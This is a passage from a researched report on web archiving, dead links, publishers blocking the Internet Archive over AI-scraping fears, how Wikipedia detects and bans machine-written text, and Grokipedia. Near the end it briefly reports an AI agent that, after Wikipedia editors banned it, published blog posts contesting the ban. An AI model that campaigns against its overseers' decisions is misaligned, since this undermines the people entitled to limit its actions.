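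His figures for links in New York Times articles from 2013 look much better. Of all the links, 40% were dead, but he counted 38% as dead but rescued, so only about 2% were dead with no copy. However, he collected the links from articles in the Wayback Machine, and he acknowledges that an archive that has copied an article is more likely to have copied the pages it links to. The Old Dominion researchers drew their addresses from the Wayback Machine's index, so every dead page in their sample had a capture.

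In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) took addresses from a web directory, a bookmarking site, a link-shortening service and search engines, and looked for them in several public archives. Between 35% and 90% of the addresses had at least one archived copy, depending on which source they came from.

### What crawlers miss

Many modern web pages arrive almost empty, and a script then fetches the text from the server. A crawler that doesn't run the script saves the page without that text. Garg and colleagues give the example of Twitter, whose archived HTML often lacks the posts. A script that needs to contact the original server will also fail at replay if the archive did not save the server's response.

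Crawlers generally can't get past a login or a paywall, and the Internet Archive does not collect pages that require a password. Archive-It, its subscription service for libraries and other institutions, lets members give the crawler their own login details. This fails on sites that use two-step logins or ask visitors to prove they are human.

Databases are even harder to archive. Suppose Tarn Hollow replaced its results page with a search box where residents could type in a street and see its lead readings. A crawler doesn't type queries, so it would save only the empty box. The archived box wouldn't work, because the readings are in a database on the town's server that the archive hasn't copied. Court files, property registers and laboratory results are often behind similar search forms. An archive can have a perfect copy of such a site's home page but none of the records someone would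 need to check a claim.

Crawlers that follow links also miss pages that no other page links to, unless someone submits the address. They may also visit a site less often for reasons unrelated to its design. The Wayback Machine's captures of news publications fell by 87% between May and October 2025 because of trouble with archiving projects, according to *Wayback Machine*, a mirrored Wikipedia article. Some site owners block the crawler on purpose, including a growing number of news publishers.

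### Repairing dead links on Wikipedia

A capture is of little use to readers who don't know it exists. On Wikipedia, the program InternetArchiveBot adds links to captures where the original links no longer work. Maximilian Doerr, a Wikipedia volunteer who became a consultant to the Internet Archive, wrote the program.

The bot requests each outside link in an article. If the server doesn't return a success code, even after redirects, the bot searches the Wayback Machine and more than 20 other archives for captures. It then adds a link to the capture closest in time to the day the editor added the link. For Tarn Hollow, it would choose the April 2021 copy over one from 2024. If it finds no usable capture, it labels the link "permanent dead link".

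By October 2018 Wikipedia had more than 9 million repaired links, nearly 6 million fixed by the bot and over 3 million by people, according to the Internet Archive's *More than 9 million broken links on Wikipedia are now rescued* (2018). Graham gave a total of 19.3 million in November 2023, when the bot was running on 310 of the 326 language editions. By April 2026 the Internet Archive counted more than 30 million across hundreds of wikis, including some outside Wikipedia. The three counts cover somewhat different things, so they show the growth only roughly.

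The label "permanent dead link" is often wrong. Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha (2022), in *Characterizing “Permanently Dead” Links on Wikipedia*, examined 10,000 links that the bot had labelled this way. Of these, 305 worked again, mostly because the site had since added a redirect to the page's new address. Another 1,082 already had a capture with a success code when the bot labelled them. The bot missed these captures because it stops waiting if the archive takes too long to answer, and then treats the link as never archived. A further 481 had captures of redirects that appeared to lead to the right page. The bot ignores all archived redirects because many lead only to a home page. After the researchers reported the missed captures, the Internet Archive ran WaybackMedic, a slower and more thorough program, over all the labelled links and repaired 20,080 of them.

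The crawler reached most of the other links too late. The team looked at 6,317 links that the Wayback Machine first captured after an editor had added them to Wikipedia, and had not copied successfully before the bot labeled them. It captured only 437 of them on the day the editor added them. Although the Internet Archive had been following new links on Wikipedia since 2013, it didn't capture many of the rest for months or years, and by then the pages had stopped working. Of the 437 same-day captures, 266 were already errors. The researchers checked such cases by hand and found that editors had mistyped the addresses.

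The Wayback Machine had no capture of any kind for 1,982 of the links, though for all but 256 of these it had working copies of other pages on the same site. Some of these links were mistyped. Others were long addresses containing the settings of a database search, such as the address of an article in a digitised newspaper collection. The settings can take so many values, and appear in any order, that no crawler could save every version.

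Other websites have begun to copy Wikipedia's approach. In February 2026 Dataconomy reported on Link Fixer, a plug-in for the publishing software WordPress that sends readers from dead links to archived copies. Its developers worked with the Wayback Machine.

The repair counts don't show how many of the captures hold the right page, and some are bound to be soft 404s, error pages that return a success code. In 2023, Graham listed soft 404s among the next problems to fix. The bot also skips pages that have drifted, because they still return a success code, so the Tarn Hollow buyer would have to think to look in the archive for the April 2021 copy.

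## Why websites are shutting archives out

Since 2025, several large publishers have blocked the Internet Archive's crawlers. They say they did so mainly because AI companies might take their articles from the archive without paying.

### How a site refuses a crawler

The mildest way for a website to refuse archives is a text file named robots.txt. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. The newspaper that covered Tarn Hollow's water test could write one line naming archive.org_bot, an Internet Archive crawler, and a second line disallowing the whole site. Crawlers that follow the convention read this file before they request anything else. Many crawler services respect it, but any bot can ignore it (The Intercept, 2023).

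Websites can also block crawlers at the server, whether or not the crawlers obey robots.txt. Every request includes the crawler's stated name and the internet address of the computer that sent it. The server, or a security company that screens its visitors, can check both against a list and return a refusal code instead of the page. The New York Times told Nieman Lab that it was "hard blocking" the Internet Archive's crawlers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also says that the paper's measures go beyond robots.txt.

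A publisher can also let an archive's crawler in but restrict what the archive shows. The Guardian does not block the Wayback Machine's crawler, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), but it had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine's address search. Its home pages and topic pages still appear there. The Guardian also withdrew from the archive's API, which lets programs request data directly.

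### Why a block on AI companies also stops a library

A newspaper can disallow OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in its robots.txt file while still allowing the Internet Archive's. But the file covers only the newspaper's own site. Once the archive has copied an article, the copy is on the archive's site and subject to its rules, and an AI company could collect it there without visiting the newspaper. Nick Heer, a designer and developer quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), points out that neither the archive nor AI companies' crawlers apply the original site's robots.txt rules to archived copies. A publisher who wants to close this route must either trust the archive to keep AI crawlers out or stop the archive from copying its site.

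The Guardian worried most about the Internet Archive's API. Robert Hahn, the newspaper's head of business affairs and licensing, said that AI businesses look for structured databases and that the API was an obvious place to plug in their machines. He considered the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data are less orderly, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to copy its paywalled pages, including those from the Internet Archive, OpenAI and Anthropic.

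### From Reddit to the local papers

In August 2025, Reddit told The Verge that it would let the Wayback Machine save only its home page because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Its statement did not name the companies. Reddit sells AI developers access to its posts, and Techdirt attributes the block to that business. The same year, USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the largest US newspaper chain, added two crawler names to its papers' robots.txt files. The New York Times disallowed an older crawler, ia_archiver, in its robots.txt file in 2023 and archive.org_bot at the end of 2025.

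Most of the figures in circulation come from two articles by Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab. The first, published on 28 January 2026, used a database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news sites, kept by the journalist Ben Welsh. It found that 241 of the sites, in nine countries, disallowed at least one of four crawler names associated with the Internet Archive, which is the figure Fortune reported.

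That count mostly reflects one company's decision. USA Today Co. owned 87% of the 241 sites but only 18% of all the news sites in the database. Both percentages work out to about 210 sites, so in early 2026 the chain's robots.txt files disallowed the archive at practically every site it had there. About 31 of the remaining 957 or so sites, or 3%, had done the same. Deck and Tameez later put the chain's share at about 80% rather than 87%, which would raise the 3% to 5%.

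By May, Deck and Tameez had updated their count to 382 sites in ten countries (*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, 2026). Of these, 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. Many belonged to five of the country's seven largest local news publishers, including McClatchy, Advance Local and two chains owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital.

The blocking did spread, but the increase of 141 sites overstates how fast. In May, the reporters also searched for Heritrix, the archive's own crawling software, which they had left out in January, and checked some sites that were not in Welsh's database. A site that had disallowed Heritrix for years could have been counted for the first time in May.

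The counts also include crawler names that may have no effect when disallowed. Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Nieman Lab that it does not use ia_archiver, ia_archiverbot or ia_archiver-web.archive.org. Nieman Lab still counted the last of these because publishers disallow it in the belief that it belongs to the archive. A site that disallows only that name may still be open to the archive. The USA Today Co. papers also disallow archive.org_bot, so this doesn't affect them. The same problem affects a separate count by the company Originality AI, cited by WIRED in April, which found 23 major news sites blocking ia_archiverbot. Fortune then described the 23 as part of Nieman Lab's 241, although the figures come from different analyses.

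Counts based on robots.txt miss blocks that aren't listed in the file, such as the Guardian's filter or blocking at the server.

Protest grew along with the blocking. More than 200 journalists signed a statement in support of the archive in April 2026, and on 3 May the campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) launched a petition asking publishers to commit to keeping the news in the Wayback Machine. An open letter to news organisations followed, promoted on 1 June in Internet Archive's *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026). Graham said in May that he was talking with many publishers. The Internet Archive's Q&A page about the blocking, last updated on 26 June, lists no publisher that has lifted its block.

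In October 2026 the Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). If AI companies started paying under common terms, publishers would have less reason to fear free copies in archives, or possibly more, since those copies would compete with something they sell.

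### What the publishers fear, and what they can show

The Times says it blocks the archive because the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies, without authorisation. The paper is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Alden's newspapers are suing them too, and in July 2025 ran an editorial in more than 60 dailies demanding permission and payment. These publishers see an archive that gives away articles as undermining both their paywalls and any licences they hope to sell. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, calls the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but expects anything in it to reach the big AI companies and many smaller developers. According to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026), the Baltimore Banner is instead worried that chatbots will cite its work improperly.

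Publishers have little direct evidence that AI companies have taken their pages from archives. The Guardian's access logs showed frequent visits from the Internet Archive's crawler, but when the paper restricted access it had not documented any AI company taking its pages from the Wayback Machine. By May no news publisher had confirmed such a case to Nieman Lab, and Deck said in a radio interview that many had acted out of fear. Reddit is the exception, though it did not name the companies involved.

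The fear has some basis. In 2023 the Washington Post analysed C4, a collection of web text that Google had used to train a language model, and found that the Wayback Machine ranked 187th among its some 15 million sites. So pages from the archive have reached at least one model's training text, although the ranking doesn't show whose pages they were. Graham later told Nieman Lab that in May 2023 an AI company briefly knocked the Internet Archive offline by sending it tens of thousands of requests a second. That company wanted the text of out-of-copyright books, not news.

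In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded". The archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, restricts bulk downloads and watches for new patterns of scraping, and its terms allow only scholarship and research. These measures make large-scale copying harder now but can't undo earlier copying, and "unfounded" goes too far given C4.

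The EFF argues that the archive has no part in the dispute over AI training, and wants the courts to settle it without any loss to the public record. According to the archive's staff, Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles in 249 languages. The EFF also argues that archiving is legal, comparing it to Google's scanning of entire books to make them searchable, which US courts accepted as fair use. The comparison is not exact, because Google showed readers short extracts, while the Wayback Machine shows whole articles. A reader commenting on the archive's appeal for signatures pointed out that public libraries generally pay for the newspaper archives they offer. How far copyright law exempts libraries is a separate question.

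The blocks also probably do little to keep articles from AI companies. A website administrator who commented on Techdirt's article had spent years trying to stop AI crawlers, which moved to cloud providers, then to commercial relay services, and then to relays that pass requests through home internet connections. The administrator had left the Internet Archive alone because it wasn't causing the trouble. Crawlers that identify themselves are the easiest to block, so these measures stop the archive more effectively than the companies they are meant for. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, calls the archive and Common Crawl "collateral damage". But Common Crawl's open data is a well-known source of training text, which makes publishers' suspicion of third-party copies easier to understand.

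### Crawlers that overload public collections

Libraries, museums and Wikipedia have a different problem with AI crawlers. They generally want people to copy their material, but the crawlers send so many requests that the sites' servers slow down or stop working.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models. Its engineers noticed how little spare capacity they had when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024 and many people played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Traffic doubled, and some of the foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour.

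Crawlers cost Wikimedia more than people do because of what they read. The foundation stores copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers and fetches everything else from its main data centres, which is more expensive. People mostly want the popular pages, while a crawler works through the obscure ones too. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Taking those shares at face value, a bot's request was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need the main data centres:

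(65 / 35) ÷ (35 / 65) ≈ 3.4.

Smaller institutions have less capacity to spare. The GLAM-E Lab, a project of New York University and the University of Exeter that works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums, surveyed 43 of them for a June 2025 report. Traffic had recently increased at 39 of them. Of those, 27 blamed bots collecting AI training data, and another seven thought such bots might be contributing. Some learned of the bots only when their online collections went down. Affected institutions were probably more willing to respond, so the survey doesn't show how common the problem is overall. Respondents also had to guess who was behind much of the traffic, since many bots hide their names.

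The institutions defend themselves by limiting requests, blocking whole ranges of internet addresses, requiring a login, or giving each visitor's browser a test to pass. Each of these can also stop an archive. Heritrix does not run scripts, so it fails any test that requires one, and the archive may save a copy of the test instead of the museum's catalogue. If the county library put its scanned laboratory reports behind such a test because bots were overloading its server, the house buyer could still read the Tarn Hollow report, but the only online copy would be on the library's server.

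The Internet Archive faces the same trade-off on its own site. Stricter limits on requests give it a better answer to the publishers, but such limits also trigger the "too many requests" errors that have shut out human readers.

### Pages never saved and pages only hidden

When a publisher asks the archive to hide its pages, the captures can survive, and the archive could show them again if the publisher changed its mind. This is probably true of the Guardian's articles, since the paper lets the crawler in. The Des Moines Register's address returns the "excluded" message, and readers can't tell which captures exist. Archives have also hidden pages by accident. The Internet Archive explained in 2017 that it used to apply a site's current robots.txt file to its old captures. When a site closed and a company that trades in web addresses took over the name, the new owner's file could hide years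 of the old site's captures.

Blocking an archive's crawler leaves older captures in place but prevents new ones, so the permanent gaps in the record grow for as long as the block lasts. If the Tarn Hollow newspaper blocked the archive in 2025, a 2021 capture of its article on the water test would still be there, but a 2026 article on new test results would be missing. If the newspaper rewrote that article a week later, no later agreement could restore the first version to the archive.

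Publishers' own files are not a reliable substitute for outside archives. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the Times thanking him for material in the Wayback Machine that the paper couldn't find in its own archives. Newspapers also close. Techdirt counts more than 2,100 closures in the United States since 2004, and the Rocky Mountain News shut in 2009 after 150 years. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering several New York counties with little local reporting, told petition readers that he depends on archived articles from papers that no longer exist. The local chains that now disallow the archive publish similar papers.

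Some readers use archive.today, a site that works around paywalls and ignores requests to exclude pages. Nobody knows for sure who runs it, which makes its copies weak evidence in a dispute over what an article originally contained.

The website administrator who commented on Techdirt's article suggests a compromise based on existing arrangements with some academic researchers. Publishers would give the Internet Archive a private feed of everything they publish, and the archive would store it without showing it until an agreed date. This would meet most of the publishers' stated objections, provided they trusted the archive to keep the files closed. The Tarn Hollow buyer still couldn't read the newspaper's article today, but the article would survive if the newspaper closed, and people could eventually read it.

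## How Wikipedia keeps its claims checkable, and how machine-written text tests it

If the newspaper blocks archives and the town has replaced its results page, the Tarn Hollow buyer may still find "4 of 60" on Wikipedia. An encyclopedia article only summarises what others have published, so it is weaker evidence than the laboratory's report. But Wikipedia publishes a dated history of its articles and the footnotes behind them, and anyone can keep a copy of both. Machine-written text makes Wikipedia's claims harder to check because its footnotes often look right but don't support the sentence.

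### How a reader can trace a sentence

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes two rules that work together with Wikipedia's verifiability policy. A guideline on reliable sources explains how to judge which publications qualify, and a policy called "no original research" keeps out unpublished analysis. If a Tarn Hollow resident tested her own tap and found lead, she could not add the result to the town's article, even if her test was sound. These rules exclude some true facts, but in principle they let readers trace every claim to a document outside Wikipedia.

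Each article also has a public edit history that shows each change's date, the account that made it, and the text before and after. The buyer could find the edit that added "4 of 60", see that it dates from spring 2021, and open the article as it stood that day. The tool WikiBlame searches the history for the edit that introduced a given phrase. A version saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is very unlikely to contain a chatbot's text. But when administrators delete an article, its history also disappears from public view. Each article has a discussion page too, where two editors who disagreed over "4" and "14" could argue about the sources, and later readers could see how they settled it.

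Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish the text as long as they give credit, and the Wikimedia Foundation offers complete copies, called dumps, for download. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) used a dump of English Wikipedia from 28 October 2025. People without a reliable internet connection can read Wikipedia offline with Kiwix, a free program. The English edition with pictures takes roughly 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A copy from 2021 would still have "4 of 60", whatever editors later did to the article. It would contain the footnote but not the town's page, so the buyer would know what to look for but couldn't read it offline.

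### Where the trail stops

Readers depend on footnotes to check a Wikipedia sentence, and more than half of the articles that Pew sampled had at least one dead link. A working link can also lead to a machine-written page. Next, a French technology news site, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated articles. Wikipedia's references link to 2,187 of these sites, more than 30,000 times in total, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). The count covers whole sites, so some of those references may lead to articles that people wrote. Truong (2026) announced in *IA et faux médias* that Wikimédia France, which supports Wikipedia in France, is working with Next on a moderation tool to deal with such sites.

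Scrutiny is also uneven. Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that the most frequently revised articles tend to get more attention from editors, and an article about a small town may have nobody watching it.

The language editions differ even more. Programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia. One user generated over a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition, and editors dispute the quality of those articles.

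An automated article can still be checkable. In 2002 a program called rambot turned US census tables into short articles about American towns, and most of today's articles on US towns and counties began that way. Tarn Hollow's article probably would have too. Rambot copied numbers into fixed sentences, so a reader could check each number against the census. A language model chooses the words and the facts, and sometimes the sources.

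### How editors find machine-written text

In December 2023, several Wikipedia editors noticed that some strange new articles used the same phrases, such as "stands as a testament" and "rich cultural heritage". They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and remove AI-written text that breaks Wikipedia's rules. Ellia Lebleu, one of the founders, gave this account in an interview that Eliza Strickland published in IEEE Spectrum on 21 October 2026. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) is an AI-written summary of it in French.

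Chatbots have since dropped many of those phrases. By 2025 the volunteers were looking for structural habits, such as grouping things in threes or denying one thing to assert another. People write like this too, so one such sentence doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the text, but a page full of them is suspicious.

Editors also look at how fast someone works. Lebleu's example is an account that posts five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes. Nobody types that fast, but a person could write the articles over several months and post them all at once.

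An invented reference is stronger evidence, because an editor can search for the book or article and find that it doesn't exist. But a typing error or a dead link can make a real source look invented. A real reference can also be useless. The volunteers found an AI-written passage in the article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, that cited a German and a French source. Both existed, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different organism.

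The project warns its own members against trusting their instincts. Heavy users of language models can tell whether a model wrote an article about 90% of the time, according to Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*. That may sound as if one accusation in ten would be wrong, but the error rate depends on how many articles are machine-written. Suppose a model wrote 20 of 100 new articles, and an expert is right about 90% of each kind. The expert correctly picks out 18 machine-written articles and wrongly picks out 8 of the 80 that people wrote, so

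8 / (18 + 8) ≈ 31%

of the accusations are false.

English Wikipedia doesn't allow quick deletion of a page on suspicion alone. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) describes the rules as of October 2026 in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. Administrators may speedily delete a page that has clear signs of machine generation, such as a leftover chatbot reply, odd technical markers or references that can't exist. They must first rule out innocent causes, and a high score from detection software isn't a valid reason for speedy deletion.

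Wikipedia has also started to look for signs of machine-written text during editing. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has warned editors who paste in a long enough passage that still contains hidden data from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. Editors can keep the text but have to give a reason. Other language editions got the warning in October. The warning doesn't catch text that someone retypes or pastes without the hidden data, and it can't show whether the sources support the passage.

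### How much of the new text is machine-written

IEEE Spectrum's article also includes an estimate of the scale of the problem, made with the detector company Pangram. Pangram's software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts at the end of 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026. These figures cover only new submissions, not Wikipedia's millions of older articles, and some drafts never become articles.

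In 2024, Princeton researchers found that detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles as AI-generated, and fewer in German, French and Italian, according to The Living Library's *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. The researchers had set the detectors to flag 1% of articles written before the language model GPT-3.5 was released. If the detectors wrongly flagged new articles at the same rate, about one flagged article in five was a false alarm.

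Pangram seems to make fewer mistakes on text that people wrote without any help. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested it on 200 human-written texts from a collection that includes Wikipedia pages, and it flagged none. With a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but that would account for at most 1.5 of the 20 percentage points. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia, reports a similar check in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles that the nonprofit's participants had created since 2022, and none from before ChatGPT came out.

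Raw shares can still mislead. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of the wider web, used a free version of the detector and found its uncorrected share much too high for the years before language models were common. When Pew Research Center compared the free version with the commercial Pangram 3.3 in August 2026, the overall percentages were reasonably close, but they differed most on pages from before ChatGPT, where the commercial version gave very low figures. Pew used the detector to follow trends across many pages, not to decide who wrote any one of them.

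Text that a person wrote and a chatbot then polished is harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the detector Pangram on abstracts of scientific papers. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but after an AI model lightly edited the abstracts, it flagged 64% of those from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's "AI" label was rarely wrong on essays from before ChatGPT, but that counting its "mixed" label as well produced many more false alarms.

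This matters for the 20% figure because Wikipedia allows some AI copy-editing. Suppose that, of 100 new articles, chatbots wrote 10 and people wrote another 14 that they then had a chatbot tidy up. If Pangram flagged all of the first group and 70% of the second, it would flag about 20 articles, about half of them written by people. Pangram may flag Wikipedia articles at a different rate than abstracts, so this example shows only how far the 20% could be from the share of articles that chatbots wrote.

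Detectors can also miss machine-written text. In the study of abstracts, fewer than 4% of the AI-written versions were still detectable after being run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords text to get past detectors. The drop from 20% to 15–16% could therefore mean that people submitted less machine-written text, or that they had become better at hiding it.

A detector score is most useful for deciding what to read first. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that the organization emails participants when the detector Pangram flags their edits, and treats the flag as a reason to check the text. In most of the articles flagged in its earlier check, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Invented sources were fairly rare, and usually the source was real but didn't contain the information.

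### The March 2026 guideline

English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-generated text in stages. In August 2025 it extended speedy deletion to AI-generated pages. A guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), told editors not to use language models to write new articles from scratch, but it did not cover additions to existing articles. Many editors saw it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). On 20 March 2026, after a vote of 44 to 2, editors replaced it with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

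The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no new content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is accurate, remove anything the model invented, and check the original article's sources.

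The first exception to Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content soon became narrower. On 22 March, the guideline on writing articles with large language models allowed models to suggest "refinements". By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the guideline, it allowed them to suggest "basic copyedits" instead. The ban was still in force in October. Editors need evidence beyond writing style before they penalise anyone for breaking it.

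The main objection to the ban is that it covers accurate text as well as inaccurate text. In 2023 the community considered a complete ban too harsh because AI tools made editors more productive. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports on an AI agent (a program that acts with little supervision) that wrote articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI. After editors banned it, it published blog posts arguing that its edits had cited verifiable sources. If they did, and the sources supported every sentence, a reader could check those articles as easily as any others.

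The argument for the ban is that volunteers have to do the checking. A chatbot can write an article with 30 footnotes in a minute, and a volunteer may need an afternoon to read the 30 sources, even if the article turns out to be accurate. Wiki Education spent a lot of staff time cleaning up after its participants, and a site with falling readership may struggle to recruit people for such work. Most of the evidence comes from models that are now out of date. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, accepts that newer models invent less, but in June 2026 he still called the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

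The same argument favours using AI to look for mistakes. If a program wrongly reports that a source doesn't support a sentence, an editor loses a few minutes checking it, and the article is no worse. One volunteer has built a tool that compares citations with the claims they are meant to support, and Lebleu says it helps but makes errors. Finding a better source is harder. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes SIDE, an AI system that suggests replacements for weak references. The Wikipedia users who tested it rejected both the old and new references twice as often as they preferred SIDE's suggestion.

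### Translation and the smaller editions

Translation is the most attractive use of AI on Wikipedia, because an article that exists only in English doesn't help people who can't read English. But it can go wrong when translators work fast. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports on OKA, an organisation that pays contractors, mostly at low rates in poorer countries, to translate articles. Their instructions were to copy text into popular chatbots and check the output, but editors still found invented material in the translations.

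On English Wikipedia, somebody is likely to notice errors in machine-written text. A small edition may have only a few active editors, and the people adding text may not speak the language. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on the Greenlandic edition. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after it, found that people who didn't know Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles, many of them with machine translators that handle the language badly. He asked for the edition to close, and the Wikimedia committee responsible for languages agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine they estimated that 40% to 60% of their editions' articles were uncorrected machine translations. Nobody seems to have measured the share across all small editions.

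To prevent this problem, the guideline requires translators to know both languages, but it applies only to English Wikipedia, and each edition makes its own rules. Bad translations in a small language can also spread. Wikipedia may be one of the largest online collections of text in that language, so translation programs learn from it and repeat the mistakes.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without human editors, on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. The company's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

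Much of the first version of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all of them, within days of the launch. About 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. They used a program to score how close in meaning the passages in each article were to those in the matching Wikipedia article, with 1 as a perfect match. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were copies too. For example, an article on an Indian power station gave Wikipedia no credit but reproduced its faulty phrase "Commissioned on 1996". So when the two encyclopedias agree on a claim, Grokipedia may add no evidence for it.

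They differ more in their sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates several hundred frequently discussed websites, and they have blacklisted some of these for poor quality.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia rates generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia rates generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
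| Citations to sites with a high score from outside raters | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows use Wikipedia's own ratings, which Musk would be unlikely to accept as neutral. Triedman also works part-time for a Wikimedia company, though this study was not part of that work. The last row doesn't depend on Wikipedia's judgement and supports the same conclusion.

Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia relies more on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified nearly 600,000 individual citations in 1,000 pairs of articles from September 2026. They found that Grokipedia relied less than Wikipedia on academic work and journalism, and more on advocacy groups, think tanks and posts by ordinary users. Classifying individual citations suits this question better,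 because a list of top sites leaves out most citations. But Mehdizadeh's team chose the articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised most often, which are probably among its best-sourced. Neither study tested whether the sources supported the claims.

PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, found such failures in November 2025. Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist added to Wikipedia's text the claim that her father had died in May 2021, but cited an article from 2017. Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found an entry that merged his career with a baseball coach's of the same name, though he also thought Grokipedia sometimes added context that Wikipedia lacked. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grokipedia's articles on politics and conspiracy theories give much the same account as Wikipedia's, but in more combative and moralising language.

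Chatbots began to use Grokipedia as a source within months. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often cited it, and The Verge found that Google's AI products, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity used it for obscure factual questions. Grokipedia's prominence in Google's results fell sharply in February. Its articles were not updated from late April until September, and readers were not told, so a chatbot that cited it in August was relying on articles at least three months old. Wikipedia's editors have since ruled it out as a source in almost all cases, partly because so much of it comes from Wikipedia.

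## Why fewer people add to shared knowledge

Wikipedia relies on volunteers to check its sentences, and many of them began as readers. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026) writes that people usually start editing when they read an article, notice an error or a gap, and click "edit". Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, wrote the essay with help from the language model Claude.

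Suppose a Tarn Hollow resident knows that the town replaced its lead pipes in 2023. If she reads "4 of 60" on Wikipedia, she might add a sentence about the new pipes, with a source. If she gets the figure from a chatbot, she may tell the chatbot that the figure is out of date, but nobody else will see her correction. The article stays out of date, and the chatbot keeps using it.

The worry that fewer people will add to shared knowledge is older than chatbots. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Dario Taraborelli, who in 2015 described a "paradox of reuse". The more useful a site's content becomes to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that wrote it.

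The evidence for this chain of events is uneven. AI summaries clearly make people less likely to click links, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, now gets only a small fraction of the new questions it once did. It is much less clear that AI is causing Wikipedia to lose editors.

### How many visits AI answers replace

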